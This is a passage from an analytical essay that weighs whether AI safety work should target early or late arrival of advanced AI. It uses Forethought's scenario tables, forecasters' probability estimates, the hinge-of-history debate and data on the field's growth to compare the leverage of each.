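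| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or cooperation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
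| **Stated value of the future** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. Values are good enough if they would lead to a near-best future after careful reflection. The last row of chances covers societies that settle on their values too early, suppress important ideas, or fail to make deals between groups that want different things. Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, but this does not change the order.

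Taylor and MacAskill both rate the 2035 scenario highest. Taylor's total for 2035 is 1.29 times the total for 2027, and MacAskill's is 1.54 times. So if someone could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, work on the 2027 scenario would have higher leverage only if they could reduce the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. These are the note's thresholds of 29% and 54%. By the same method, the 2045 scenario has higher leverage than the 2035 one only if the reduction there is at least 58% larger on MacAskill's figures, or 93% larger on Taylor's. Correcting Taylor's multiplication lowers the 93% to about 75%.

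None of these thresholds includes the probability of the scenarios. If someone gives the 2027 scenario a 10% chance and the 2035 scenario 30%, the threshold for near-term work is three times as high, about 3.9 on Taylor's figures and 4.6 on MacAskill's. If the later scenario will also receive ten times as much work, near-term work has a tenfold advantage under logarithmic returns, which is enough to pass both thresholds, but an advantage of only about 3.2 under square-root returns, which is too small to pass either. In this example, the value of the future affects the answer less than the probabilities and the rate at which returns diminish do.

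### The reasons behind the numbers

MacAskill and Taylor expect AI to improve more slowly after AI development is automated if that happens later. Better software, chip designs and chip factories can each help to produce better AI, which then improves them further. Software improves fastest, and AI researchers will probably automate it first. If each improvement is harder than people expect, that would also delay advanced AI and slow what follows. A slower transition would give institutions more warning and more time to use AI systems to understand and solve the problems. MacAskill and Taylor expect this to help most with dangers nearly everyone would want to avoid, such as pandemics and wars, and less with a gradual corruption of people's values.

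A later transition could instead be faster, because the world may have much more computing power by then, and AI may arrive through a new idea that can suddenly use all of it. Taylor's falling estimates of coup risk in the United States partly assume a slower transition, so they would then look too optimistic.

China is the main reason that the 2045 scenario does not come out best. On Taylor's figures, China's chance of a decisive strategic advantage rises from 10% in 2027 to 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, while the American chance falls from 85% to 55% and 35%. Taylor puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China has such an advantage. If the United States has it, the risk is 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. American dominance therefore contributes about 19 percentage points of risk in 2027, 5.5 in 2035 and 2.5 in 2045, while Chinese dominance contributes 5,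 15 and 25, so their sum is lowest in 2035.

MacAskill and Taylor's note gives some reasons to expect the United States to lose its lead, though one reader objected that it hardly explains this. China may learn to make advanced chips at home, and if progress in the 2040s depends on building many factories quickly, China may be better at that. These are good reasons to think the American lead will shrink, but weaker grounds for any particular number.

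The ranking does not depend only on how the first row treats China. If concentration of power were no more likely under Chinese dominance than Taylor thinks it would be under American dominance, the total for 2035 would rise to about 0.31 and the corrected total for 2045 to about 0.20. Most of the remaining gap comes from the rows on values and reflection, where Taylor calls the numbers "illegible guesses". In the last row, Taylor thinks people are less likely to avoid such failures in 2045 than in 2027, while MacAskill thinks they are more likely to. Open societies seem better at letting good ideas win, but MacAskill gives some weight to the possibility that advanced AI will spread false ideas so persuasive that only a state with tight control over information could resist them.

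The same two rows account for most of the difference between 2027 and 2035. MacAskill and Taylor say the 2027 scenario is worse mainly because of concentration of power, but the row with that title raises the 2035 total by only 5% for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill. The values row raises it by 14% and 22%. Concentration of power also affects the values row, since a group of a hundred rulers is too large to count as extreme concentration but may still contain nobody with good enough values.

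Other catastrophes hardly affect the totals. MacAskill and Taylor say the years before very advanced AI may be unusually dangerous, because AI could help people design pandemics and great powers could be tempted to fight before a rival pulls ahead. The later advanced AI arrives, the more of these years there are. An answer in the 2020 discussion *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* discounts later scenarios because a world war or a collapse in society's ability to reason together might end people's influence before AI arrives. But Taylor's estimate of the chance of avoiding these catastrophes falls by only two percentage points between 2027 and 2045, and MacAskill's falls by three.

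MacAskill and Taylor warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 scenario first. The table supports this, since Taylor's estimates for 2027 and 2035 differ by eight percentage points on values and five on reflection, and swapping them would put 2027 about 20% ahead. Before the exercise, they had thought that later scenarios probably had the highest value, because early ones seemed so chaotic. They became unsure mainly because of the point about China. They consider the concept more important than the numbers. The evidence is a reason to ask how good the future would be in each scenario, but it does not show which scenario is best.

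### Different advice for different people

Forethought's advice depends on what people have to offer and what they are trying to achieve.

| Who | Scenario to focus on | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start at once on takeover risk | 2027 | They can probably reduce the risk by enough extra to pass the threshold |
| Funders who want to reduce takeover risk | About 2035 | They can spend large sums more productively, and the future is worth more |
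| People who want to improve a future without a takeover | 2045, tentatively | People are more likely to have avoided a takeover |

The argument for the first group is close to the usual near-term argument. Later on, governments and other institutions will probably have learned about takeover risk and begun to spend heavily on reducing it, and the risk will probably be lower. A lower risk also limits how much anyone can reduce it, since a risk of three percent can't be cut by five percentage points.

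MacAskill and Taylor doubt that funders could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, because skilled people would be in short supply. A slower transition might also give funders time to hire human-level AI systems for the most important projects. They could employ as many equally skilled copies as the work required, without a long search for candidates. This reason for aiming at 2035 is separate from the returns on invested money, and it holds only if people can control such systems well enough to trust their work.

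MacAskill and Taylor think the chance of avoiding a takeover is higher in later scenarios, and the advice to the last group starts from this. People will have done more safety research by then, and a slower transition makes it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and train stronger ones. MacAskill and Taylor see one good reason to doubt this. Today's systems acquire a detailed understanding of human values by learning from human writing, and a later method might lack this advantage.

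How much this matters depends on how dangerous early arrival is. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% in 2027 and 90% in 2045, the same improvement to the future is worth 1.5 times as much in 2045. If the chances are 10% and 90%, it is worth nine times as much. So this part of the advice matters most to people who think early arrival is nearly hopeless. For more optimistic people, the difference is modest, and a larger near-term opportunity could easily outweigh it. MacAskill and Taylor do not know whether people can improve the future more in early or late scenarios, partly because safety researchers may have less influence over the leading AI projects later.

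The factors in MacAskill and Taylor's table favor 2035 for at least some of this work. Suppose a project raises the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power by five percentage points whenever AI arrives. If Taylor's other factors stay the same, this adds 0.014 to the value of the future in the 2027 scenario, 0.017 in the 2035 scenario and 0.010 in the 2045 scenario. The project would do more good in 2045 than in 2035 only if people were at least 64% more likely to avoid a takeover in 2045, which is impossible if their chance in 2035 is already above 61%. MacAskill and Taylor made the table for a different purpose, and a five-point gain may be easier to achieve at one date than another. But the example shows that the value of a future matters to people trying to improve it as well as to those trying to prevent a takeover, because improving one condition for a good future does less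 when the other conditions are likely to fail.

### Replies

In the discussion under *Broad timelines*, Greenblatt wrote that the counterargument he found most sympathetic rests on this last group. It holds that much of the field's work should aim at better futures, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives later. He disagreed with both claims but was very uncertain. If only the second is right, a few specialists should plan for later dates, and most people can still concentrate on the near term. If both are right, the advice that most people should focus on early AI no longer holds, even for those who share his view of how soon it may come. Greenblatt also wrote that his belief that riskier scenarios offer more leverage depends on his own views about the level of risk. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve, that belief is correct as long as the chance stays above 50%.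 Below that, more risk means less leverage, unless the extra risk comes from a lack of work.

Delaney lists the possibility of better futures among the reasons to act on longer timelines, and adds that China's position may reduce their value. A reader of that essay thought such general lists leave people too much to work out for themselves. The reader suggested a grid with specific projects in the rows, such as international agreements on computing power or AI tools for better reasoning, and arrival dates in the columns. Each cell would contain a rough rating of leverage. A project that rates highly in every column would be a good choice for someone with no firm view about dates. People could fill in the grid without agreeing on whether the 2035 future is worth 0.27 or 0.068.

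Ord is closer to MacAskill and Taylor. A week before their note appeared, he proposed a public debate, under *Propose a debate topic*, on whether effective altruists give too little weight to longer timelines. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, he still argued for hedging but accepted that near-term work has a further advantage, because it prepares for the period when society is least ready. A lack of preparation makes early arrival more dangerous, but it makes near-term work more valuable only if people can do enough about it in the time available.

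### When people can change the date

These comparisons take the date of AI's arrival as fixed. For anyone who can influence the date, the value of each scenario matters directly. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% in 2027 and 80% in 2035. On Taylor's figures, the expected value of the future is 0.147 if AI arrives in 2027 and 0.216 if it arrives in 2035. Delaying AI from 2027 to 2035 would do slightly more good than removing all takeover risk from the 2027 scenario, which would raise its expected value only to 0.21.

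That comparison probably overstates the benefit of delay. In the note, the 2035 scenario is better partly because AI that takes until 2035 to build is likely to be hard to improve. If governments held back AI that companies could have built in 2027, it would be no harder to improve, and the eventual transition might be just as fast. The other benefits of a later date, such as more safety research and more experienced institutions, would still apply.

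Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered a similar problem in 2014. They thought that a slow takeoff might bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before it, and that this work could be several times more valuable because it would be less nearsighted. They therefore wanted everyone to push for a slow takeoff when they had the chance, even though technical researchers could reasonably prepare for a fast one. People choosing a strategy for the field could not reasonably assume a fast takeoff, because their strategy might affect its speed.

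Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of AI modelled on the brain. People would find such a system hard to understand and control, which makes it a bad kind of AI to have in a fast takeoff. But the system might also find itself hard to understand, which would slow its self-improvement. Someone who planned only for a fast takeoff would oppose building it, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that people who could influence the speed of takeoff should perhaps prefer it.

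## Expert judgements of probability and leverage

The break-even calculation requires estimates of probability and leverage, and both depend on judgement. Estimates of leverage are far rarer than forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which forecasters publish several times a year. In November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates much earlier.

### How likely early arrival seems in late 2026

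In early November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution was then five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, one of the group, had previously given an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The whole group now thinks such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

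In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was "moderately bearish in the short term", arguing that if AI companies were close to a system that learns like a person, they would not need to train their models on one skill after another, such as using a web browser. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But by 13 November, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps by 2027. His reasons include AI's rapid progress in fields where answers can be checked, and METR's findings after three months inside Anthropic. Three days later he published an interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), in which Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful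 enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the new forecasts are less wrong than the old ones, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), written a month before METR's estimate, predicts that models will soon be superhuman at the engineering side of AI research. Lambert expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in nature.

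Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in late November. According to Patel's summary, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. As of July 2026, Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years away to more than a hundred.

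The last column of the table gives the leverage that near-term work needs, relative to later work, to break even, assuming that neither kind of work helps in the other scenario.

| Forecaster | Event | Chance | Leverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | Over 50% | Less than 1 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | About 20% | 4 |
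| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year | 1 in 3 | 2 |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Full automation of AI research by September 2028 | 25% | 3 |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Full automation of AI research by March 2031 | 50% | 1 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI within five years | 20% | 4 |

These forecasts are about different events, and most are not about when people lose their influence over the outcome, which matters most here. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when a company builds a system with some capability from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The near-term argument is about how much work people can do before that point. If people keep their influence for two years after a company automates its research, Greenblatt's even chance of automation by March 2031 means an even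 chance of losing that influence by March 2033.

Some of the forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down. Since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, Kokotajlo's group has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A planner needs a probability of early arrival that accounts for possible slowdowns. Someone who gives early arrival a 50% chance under the group's assumption, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out, should use 40%. The leverage needed then rises from 1 to 1.5.

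Kokotajlo's estimates also show how quickly the inputs can change. Early in 2026, his distribution gave a 28% chance of AI as good as top human experts by the end of the current presidential term in January 2029. By November, he gave more than 50% for a very similar event by almost the same date. The leverage needed therefore fell from 2.6 to below 1, though the new assumption about slowdowns may explain part of the change. A student who chose a two-year degree based on the first estimate would have had to reconsider within a year.

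### What higher probabilities change

If the near-term scenario has a 25% probability, near-term work needs three times the leverage of later work to match its expected value. If the later scenario will receive ten times as much work in total, neglectedness alone gives near-term work an advantage of ten times under logarithmic returns and about 3.2 times under square-root returns, so it passes the threshold in both cases. At a 5% probability, the threshold would be 19 times, and neither advantage would be enough. A planner who accepts the 2026 probabilities therefore has much less need to know how fast returns diminish. The median estimate that Cotton-Barratt collected in 2015 implied a threshold of about 4.5, which the same advantage would pass only under logarithmic returns, although "soon" then covered twenty years instead of two or three.

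Even the gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo may not matter for some decisions. Suppose near-term work has five times the leverage of later work. With a 20% chance of early arrival, near-term work is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 and later work is worth 0.8. With a 50% chance, the figures are 2.5 and 0.5, so both forecasters should choose near-term work. If near-term work has only three times the leverage, later work is better at 20%, by 0.8 to 0.6, but near-term work is still better at 50%. Patel reports that the two agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that the world needs a plan in either case.

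For anyone who puts the probability of early arrival above 50%, late arrival is less likely, so work on late scenarios needs more leverage to take priority. At 60%, it needs 1.5 times as much. By MacAskill's estimates in the Forethought note, it would have about that much, since an equal reduction in takeover risk does 1.54 times as much good in 2035 as in 2027. But later scenarios will probably also receive more work in total, which lowers the value of adding to it.

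A higher probability of very early arrival also changes leverage, because it usually means there is less time to act. Mowshowitz has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company builds it in 2027. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If they are right, much of the leverage in a 2027 scenario lies in delaying superintelligence past 2027. Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and Mowshowitz also says people need more time. Someone who cannot influence a pause, and whose project needs three years, gains nothing from learning that the deadline is probably one year away.

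Mowshowitz concludes from this that a plan is bad if it works only when events happen after 2027, or if it fails when they have not happened by the end of 2027.

### Forecasts that share a source

Several people shortened their timelines in the same month, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because many of them were reacting to the same METR report. Mowshowitz thinks they should have made much of the change months earlier, because the report largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace. The forecasters also influence each other. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timeline when Patel's interview with Christiano came out, and *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) describes the interview as pushing him further in that direction. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with significant parts of the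 November essay.

In the August update, one of Kokotajlo's inputs is how long AI's boost to programmers' speed takes to double. Surveys of Anthropic employees suggested about three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the true figure was longer. Levin in turn defers to Greenblatt on capability timelines. Greenblatt tries to limit such chains of deference by stating probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, though he says his views come from talking to many people.

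Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of extrapolating AI progress gave nearly the same date. One used AI's help with coding, another used company revenue, and the third used the length of tasks that AI can complete. Their agreement is some reason for confidence, but people in his group, the AI Futures Project, chose the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". Its members also adjust their results by judgement. Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance that by January 2030 there would be an automated coder, meaning AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Halstead cut this to 60% because the model seemed too confident. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months before the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*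 (2026), partly because the group switched to a new version of METR's measurements.

A standard formula shows how much shared sources reduce the value of a large sample. If each pair of forecasters' errors has correlation *r*, then averaging *n* forecasts is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For example, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) has 59 respondents, who answered in February before the Summit on Existential Security. Their answers carry about as much information as nine independent ones if the correlation between them is 0.1, and about as much as two if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is unlikely to be near zero among people who attend the same meetings and read the same forecasts.

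The median respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Because this definition includes manual jobs, some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone, and one said one to three years earlier. At the median probabilities, the leverage thresholds given earlier imply that work aimed at AGI by 2030 needs a threefold leverage advantage, and work aimed at AGI by 2033 needs none.

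Readers of the survey objected to the choice of people. One guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk, and called the effect an echo chamber. Another pointed out that people who think AGI is far off seldom become AI safety leaders. Half of the Summit attendees gave median dates between 2031 and 2036. One commenter read the published graph from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers as showing that half of their median dates for full automation fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120. Selection probably explains part of the difference. But the researchers were also forecasting a more demanding event, and they answered before more than two years of rapid progress, so their dates are a poor guide to what they would say now.

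National security professionals are a useful check because most of them do not work on AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most survey respondents expect systems like AGI within a few years, with superintelligence soon after. However, the full report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), names the Future of Life Institute as a supporter and partner, and the institute is an interested party because it campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Officials also read the same news as everyone else, so their forecasts are not fully independent.

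### Levin's calculation with other multipliers

In *Timelines to what?*, Levin weights the importance of decisions by leverage, a rare published attempt to put numbers on leverage in each period. In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed "something like" the probabilities Levin starts from, though they imply noticeably later dates than Greenblatt's own forecast for the automation of AI research.

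The third column below shows Levin's result, which uses multipliers of 3, 1 and ⅓. The fourth shows the same calculation with milder multipliers of 1.5, 1 and ⅔.

| Period | Greenblatt's share | With 3, 1 and ⅓ | With 1.5, 1 and ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

With the milder multipliers, the years before 2029 still get more weight than their 15%, but no period stands out. The years after 2036 again have the largest share. Someone could accept that near-term work has 50% more leverage than work on the next two periods, and more than twice as much as work on the distant future, without concluding that most people should focus on the near term.

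Greenblatt's shares matter as much as Levin's multipliers. Suppose that, after the news of November 2026, someone doubles the share before 2029 to 30% and shrinks the others in proportion. The earliest period then gets 43% with the milder multipliers, almost the same as with Levin's multipliers and the original shares. With both the new shares and Levin's multipliers, it gets 65%.

Smaller multipliers also make individual choices closer. Levin's student can take a job at once or first spend two years on a degree that adds 40% to later effectiveness. With Levin's threefold multiplier, the job scores 15 × 3 + 25 + 20 = 90 and the degree scores (25 + 20) × 1.4 = 63. With a multiplier of 1.5, the job scores 67.5, only about 7% more than the degree. If the degree added 60% instead, it would score 72, which beats the job under the smaller multiplier but falls well short of it under Levin's. The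 student's estimate of the degree's value therefore matters much more if the leverage advantage is modest than if it is large.

Levin does not conclude that the AI safety field should change course. He is not sure that its current mix of work differs much from the one his weighted shares suggest.

### What estimates of leverage can show

Levin adapted his multipliers from the 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving, where he works, but he gives neither the wording of its question nor the number of people who answered it. Both could matter. Grantmakers may answer differently if they are thinking about an extra dollar rather than an extra researcher, because money, unlike working time, can be saved for later. The answers also date from two years before the latest forecasts, when "before 2029" left more than four years to act instead of two.

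Averaging experts' estimates of leverage can create an apparent advantage for either near-term or later work, depending on how the question is worded. Suppose one person thinks near-term work has four times the leverage of later work, and another thinks it has a quarter. The average of 4 and ¼ is about 2.1, which seems to favour near-term work. But if they had been asked for the leverage of later work relative to near-term work, they would have answered ¼ and 4, and the same average would have favoured later work. Using a median, as Levin does, largely avoids this problem, but it hides how much people disagree. A median of 3 could come from answers between 2 and 4 or from answers between 0.1 and 100.

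People can check forecasts of AI progress against events, but they can't check estimates of leverage in the same way. In August, Kokotajlo's group compared the predictions in *AI 2027* with events and found that progress was running at about 70–90% of the predicted speed. For leverage, people will observe only one arrival date, and even then they will not see what would have happened if they had worked on something else. Someone who has overestimated near-term leverage by a factor of five for ten years may never find out, and asking more people who make the same error will not correct it.

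Many respondents also have something to gain from the answer. Staff at a funder that is rapidly increasing its spending have a reason to believe that money does more good now. Some summit attendees work for organisations that compete for the resources the survey asked about. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. This could reflect bias, but people who think a problem is urgent also have good reason to work on it and to want more money for it. Survey respondents who do near-term work will therefore tend to report high near-term leverage whether or not they are right. People who have built careers around slow projects have the opposite incentive.

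These estimates are more useful for finding which disagreements matter. If a student would change their decision only when the multiplier falls below 1.2, and everyone they ask says at least 2, they have little reason to argue about whether it is 2 or 5. If the answers range from 0.5 to 5, the student should look for better evidence before relying on any average. It would also help to ask for estimates of leverage on a named project at a stated date, with reasons, because "near-term work" covers both a three-month security upgrade and a treaty that could not be ready in time.

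Levin suggested something similar in *tlevin's Quick takes* in March 2025, when he doubted that neglectedness was a helpful guide at all. He proposed looking at existing projects, rather than counting the people working on them, and asking whether one could improve the projects, find easy gains others had missed, or make those people more effective. He added that many people working on something is weak evidence that the work is important or tractable. Dickens disagreed and still considered neglectedness a strong rule of thumb. In his 2026 calculation, Levin gives neglectedness and tractability as his two reasons for a higher near-term multiplier. Anyone who shares his earlier doubts can test the multiplier by looking at the projects that could finish before 2029 and asking what one more person would add to each.

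## What the record shows about early influence

People can check some of the assumptions behind an estimate of leverage, even though they cannot check the estimate itself against events. The twelve years since Ord wrote about the timing of work on existential risk are long enough to show how fast the field grew, who gained access to the leading AI companies and what became of the first research. A more general reason for doubt is that people in many periods have had grounds for thinking that they lived at the decisive moment in history, and most of them must have been wrong.

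### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and expected the next few centuries to be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that people today are very unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live. He measures a period's influence by the expected good that someone could do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it for later. This measure resembles leverage, except that it averages over everything that might happen instead of assuming that one scenario is real. It also depends on what people know, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of later history but had no way of finding that out would not count as influential.

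MacAskill's first argument starts from base rates. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a given person is among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. A just-significant result from a randomised trial provides a factor of about three, and the evidence for a decisive century consists mostly of informal arguments. MacAskill thinks anyone who reaches such an improbable conclusion should suspect a mistake in their reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect it wasn't shuffled. People also notice the importance of their own time more easily than that of other times. He cites Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher, who told his ruler that the chance to conquer the feudal lords was "the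 one moment in 10,000 ages".

MacAskill's second argument is that later people know more. An educated European in 1600 would have done better to pass money on to the present than to spend it trying to improve the distant future, because people then knew little science and held moral views that most people now reject. Knowledge is still growing, so people in later centuries will probably use resources better than people today. He treats both arguments as reasons to invest, which for him includes recruiting more altruists as well as saving money.

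Ord had already replied to an earlier version, MacAskill's 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He agreed that the evidence could not overcome a starting probability as low as MacAskill's, but thought that probability was wrong. Extinction or an event that fixes humanity's values for good can happen only once, so the chance that a given century contains the decisive event should fall over time.

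Ord illustrated this with Laplace's law of succession, a rule for events of unknown frequency. If something has not happened in *n* periods, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it happens in the next one. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count people instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the chance becomes about 5%, or 2.5% under a variant of the rule that he likes better. The post had suggested 1 in 100,000. Fairly ordinary evidence could raise Ord's figure above 10%.

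MacAskill answered that the same rule gives absurd results elsewhere. The first person who ever lived would have had to give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew billions would follow. The result also depends on whether counting starts with the first humans, the first farms or the first mammals. Ord replied that he would use the rule only when nobody knows how many people there will be, or when one event prevents later ones. He added that MacAskill's method proves too much, since it implies almost no chance of extinction in the next century.

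In his 2020 paper, MacAskill called Ord's proposal a red herring. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) finds ambiguities in MacAskill's definition and criticises both of his arguments. *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* rejects only the starting probability in MacAskill's base-rate argument, and accepts the rest if that probability is as low as he says. A commenter on the 2019 post averaged over many simple patterns of influence and got a third answer, a better than even chance that the most influential moment is already past and a 2% chance that it falls in the next ten centuries.

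The choice between 2027 and 2035 depends very little on who is right. Suppose transformative AI is certain to arrive within thirty years and equally likely to arrive in each of them. The chance that it arrives in the next three years is then 10%. Raising that to 25% takes evidence that triples the odds, which is about as strong as MacAskill allows for one trial. The claim about all of history needed evidence that multiplied the odds by ten million. MacAskill also considers a version of that claim limited to the next thousand years, and still doubts that people today can do the most good. But someone choosing between two dates in the same generation needs to compare just those dates. The near-term argument requires only that people have more leverage if AI arrives early than if it arrives late, not that the 2020s are special.

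The argument from growing knowledge applies better to short periods. MacAskill notes that researchers learned how well deep learning works only in the previous decade, and that this taught them a good deal about what technical safety research should look like. This is the same problem as Ord's nearsightedness. It is a reason to delay research on 2045 scenarios but not research on 2028 scenarios, because nobody will be able to do that work later with better knowledge. MacAskill also suspects that people with long-term aims have less influence in times of rapid change, since their plans rest on predictions that soon fail. If so, the present decade is a bad time for slow projects in particular.

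### How much the field has grown

The near-term argument assumes that far more people and money will go into AI safety if the deadline is late. Growth since 2014 gives some idea of how much more. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives the earliest figures, which cover organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI did nearly all of this work. By 2016, more than fifty organisations had programmes.

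*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* adds up the main grants for 2024. The table's totals for 2025 and 2026 come from adding up the funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Year | Funding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | AI Impacts |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | AI Impacts |
| 2024 | $111 million | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
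| 2025 | About $570 million | Sum of Manifund's figures |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion (expected) | Sum of Manifund's figures |

By the table's figures, funding grew about 170-fold between 2015 and 2025, or 67% a year. The real rate is uncertain because the sources cover different things. Coefficient Giving says it alone committed $168 million in 2024, more than the table's total for the whole field, so part of the jump in 2025 comes from a broader definition. Manifund lists $1 billion for Coefficient Giving in 2026, but that includes money for other catastrophic risks. Some money is also counted twice because one funder gave it to another.

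Growth in spending also overstates growth in the work done. AI Impacts points out that a researcher who moves from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI may cost about ten times as much without doing ten times as much good. Several researchers made such moves in 2016.

Counts of people working on AI safety show slower growth. At the end of 2016, MIRI had the largest technical team, with seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. Roughly 300 people worked on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 600 did in 2025. Over the same period, the number in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from roughly 100 to about 500. The 2022 and 2025 counts cover organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so they miss many academics and Chinese groups, and they include some staff who work on other things. The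 technical workforce has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. The total workforce grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, though the 2022 count was less thorough.

A simple formula turns a growth rate into a ratio of total work. If the amount of work done each year grows steadily at a continuous rate *g*, then all the work done so far grows at the same rate. The total by a deadline that comes Δ*T* years later is therefore larger by a factor of

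e^(*g*Δ*T*)

The table applies this to the three dates in the Forethought note. The first two scenarios are eight years apart, and the first and last are eighteen years apart.

| Growth rate *g* | 2035 total relative to 2027 | 2045 total relative to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 19% (technical staff since 2010) | 4.6 | 31 |
| 25% | 7.4 | 90 |
| 34% (all staff, 2022–2025) | 15 | 430 |

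In 2015, Cotton-Barratt asked researchers how much relevant work later scenarios would receive compared with sooner ones. Their guesses ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much, with a median of 10. Their "soon" and "later" were decades apart, and if the typical gap was about 35 years, a ratio of 10 implies growth of under 7% a year. The field has since grown much faster than that, although their figures also allowed for some work being less relevant.

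A tenfold ratio is a lot to expect between 2027 and 2035, however, because it requires growth of about 33% a year for eight years. At the long-run growth rate of technical staff, the ratio is 4.6. That gives a leverage advantage of 4.6 under logarithmic returns and 2.1 under square-root returns. A near-term scenario with a 25% chance needs an advantage of three, so it meets that threshold only under logarithmic returns. With a tenfold ratio, it would meet the threshold under both.

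Growth could also stop. If staff numbers levelled off at the end of 2026 after growing 21% a year, the total staff-years worked by the end of 2035 would be only about 2.3 times the total by the end of 2027. Neglectedness would then give near-term work a small advantage at best.

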